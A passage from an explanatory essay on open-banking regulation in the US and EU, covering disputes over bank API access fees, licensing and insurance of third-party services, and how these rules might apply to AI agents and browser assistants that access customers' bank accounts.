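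According to the Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking*, technical barriers and a lack of standardisation still limit the use of open banking in the United States. An American app may therefore have to work with banks whose APIs differ, and with some banks that offer no API.

### Who pays for the API

The main American dispute is about fees. The 2024 rule prohibited banks from charging third parties for access. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) cites a June report by the law firm Ballard Spahr that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on what the CFPB decides about fees.

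Banks have a fair point that APIs cost money to build, run and protect, and that the companies using them make money from the data. But at a hypothetical one cent per request, an app that checked an account four times a day would owe $14.60 a year for each customer. A free budgeting app might shut down or go back to asking for passwords. Unbrowse's fees for shared endpoints could likewise push users back to other methods if they were too high.

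In Europe, banks in practice couldn't charge outside services for basic access, because those services need no contract with the bank. The new regulation keeps this principle because its drafters feared that introducing a charge could seriously damage competition. Banks can still charge for extra services that the law doesn't require, such as scheduling future payments of varying amounts, which gives them a reason to build better APIs.

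### What carries over to AI agents

Amazon can block a shopping agent that identifies itself, but an honest, licensed app risks little by identifying itself to a European bank. Under the new text, the bank can refuse a licensed service only if it has evidence that the service gained unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the case to its supervisor.

Extending this requirement to all software would be much harder. Banks are relatively few and already have licences and supervisors, yet obstacles have persisted for years. Nobody supervises the invoicing company's API, and there are far more companies like it than there are banks.

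Bank accounts also need only a few operations. Open banking mostly involves reading data, and a payment has a payee and an amount that a bank can check. The new regulation forbids payment initiation services from changing either. An equally simple rule is hard to write for an agent asked to "clean up" four hundred customer records, because the request doesn't specify the intended result.

The outside services are also registered firms that can pay for their mistakes. The new directive, whose text is in the Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026), requires them to have professional insurance or a comparable guarantee. An agent that someone runs on a laptop has no authorisation number, and its developer may have no insurance.

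A certificate identifies the firm but doesn't show whether its agent understood the customer. If a licensed payment service's AI agent misreads two reminders as two invoices and pays the bakery twice, the certificate is valid both times. Another part of the new regulation would protect the customer more. Under it, banks should let customers set a maximum amount per payment, day or week, and that limit applies whatever caused the mistake.

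The new regulation's articles on access to bank accounts don't mention AI agents. A company whose agent reads customers' accounts from its own servers would probably need a licence, like any other account information service. The rule is less clear for a browser assistant like Comet's, which works on the customer's own computer with her login. If its developer counts as providing an account information service, the assistant will have to identify itself and use the bank's API. If the law instead treats the assistant as the customer's own tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under American hacking law, the assistant could keep using her bank's website with all of her permissions.

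In the United States, Section 1033 covers consumers and their "agents, trustees, or representatives", according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. The CFPB has asked who should count as a representative. Under that law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another, so the company behind an AI model may qualify even though the model does not.
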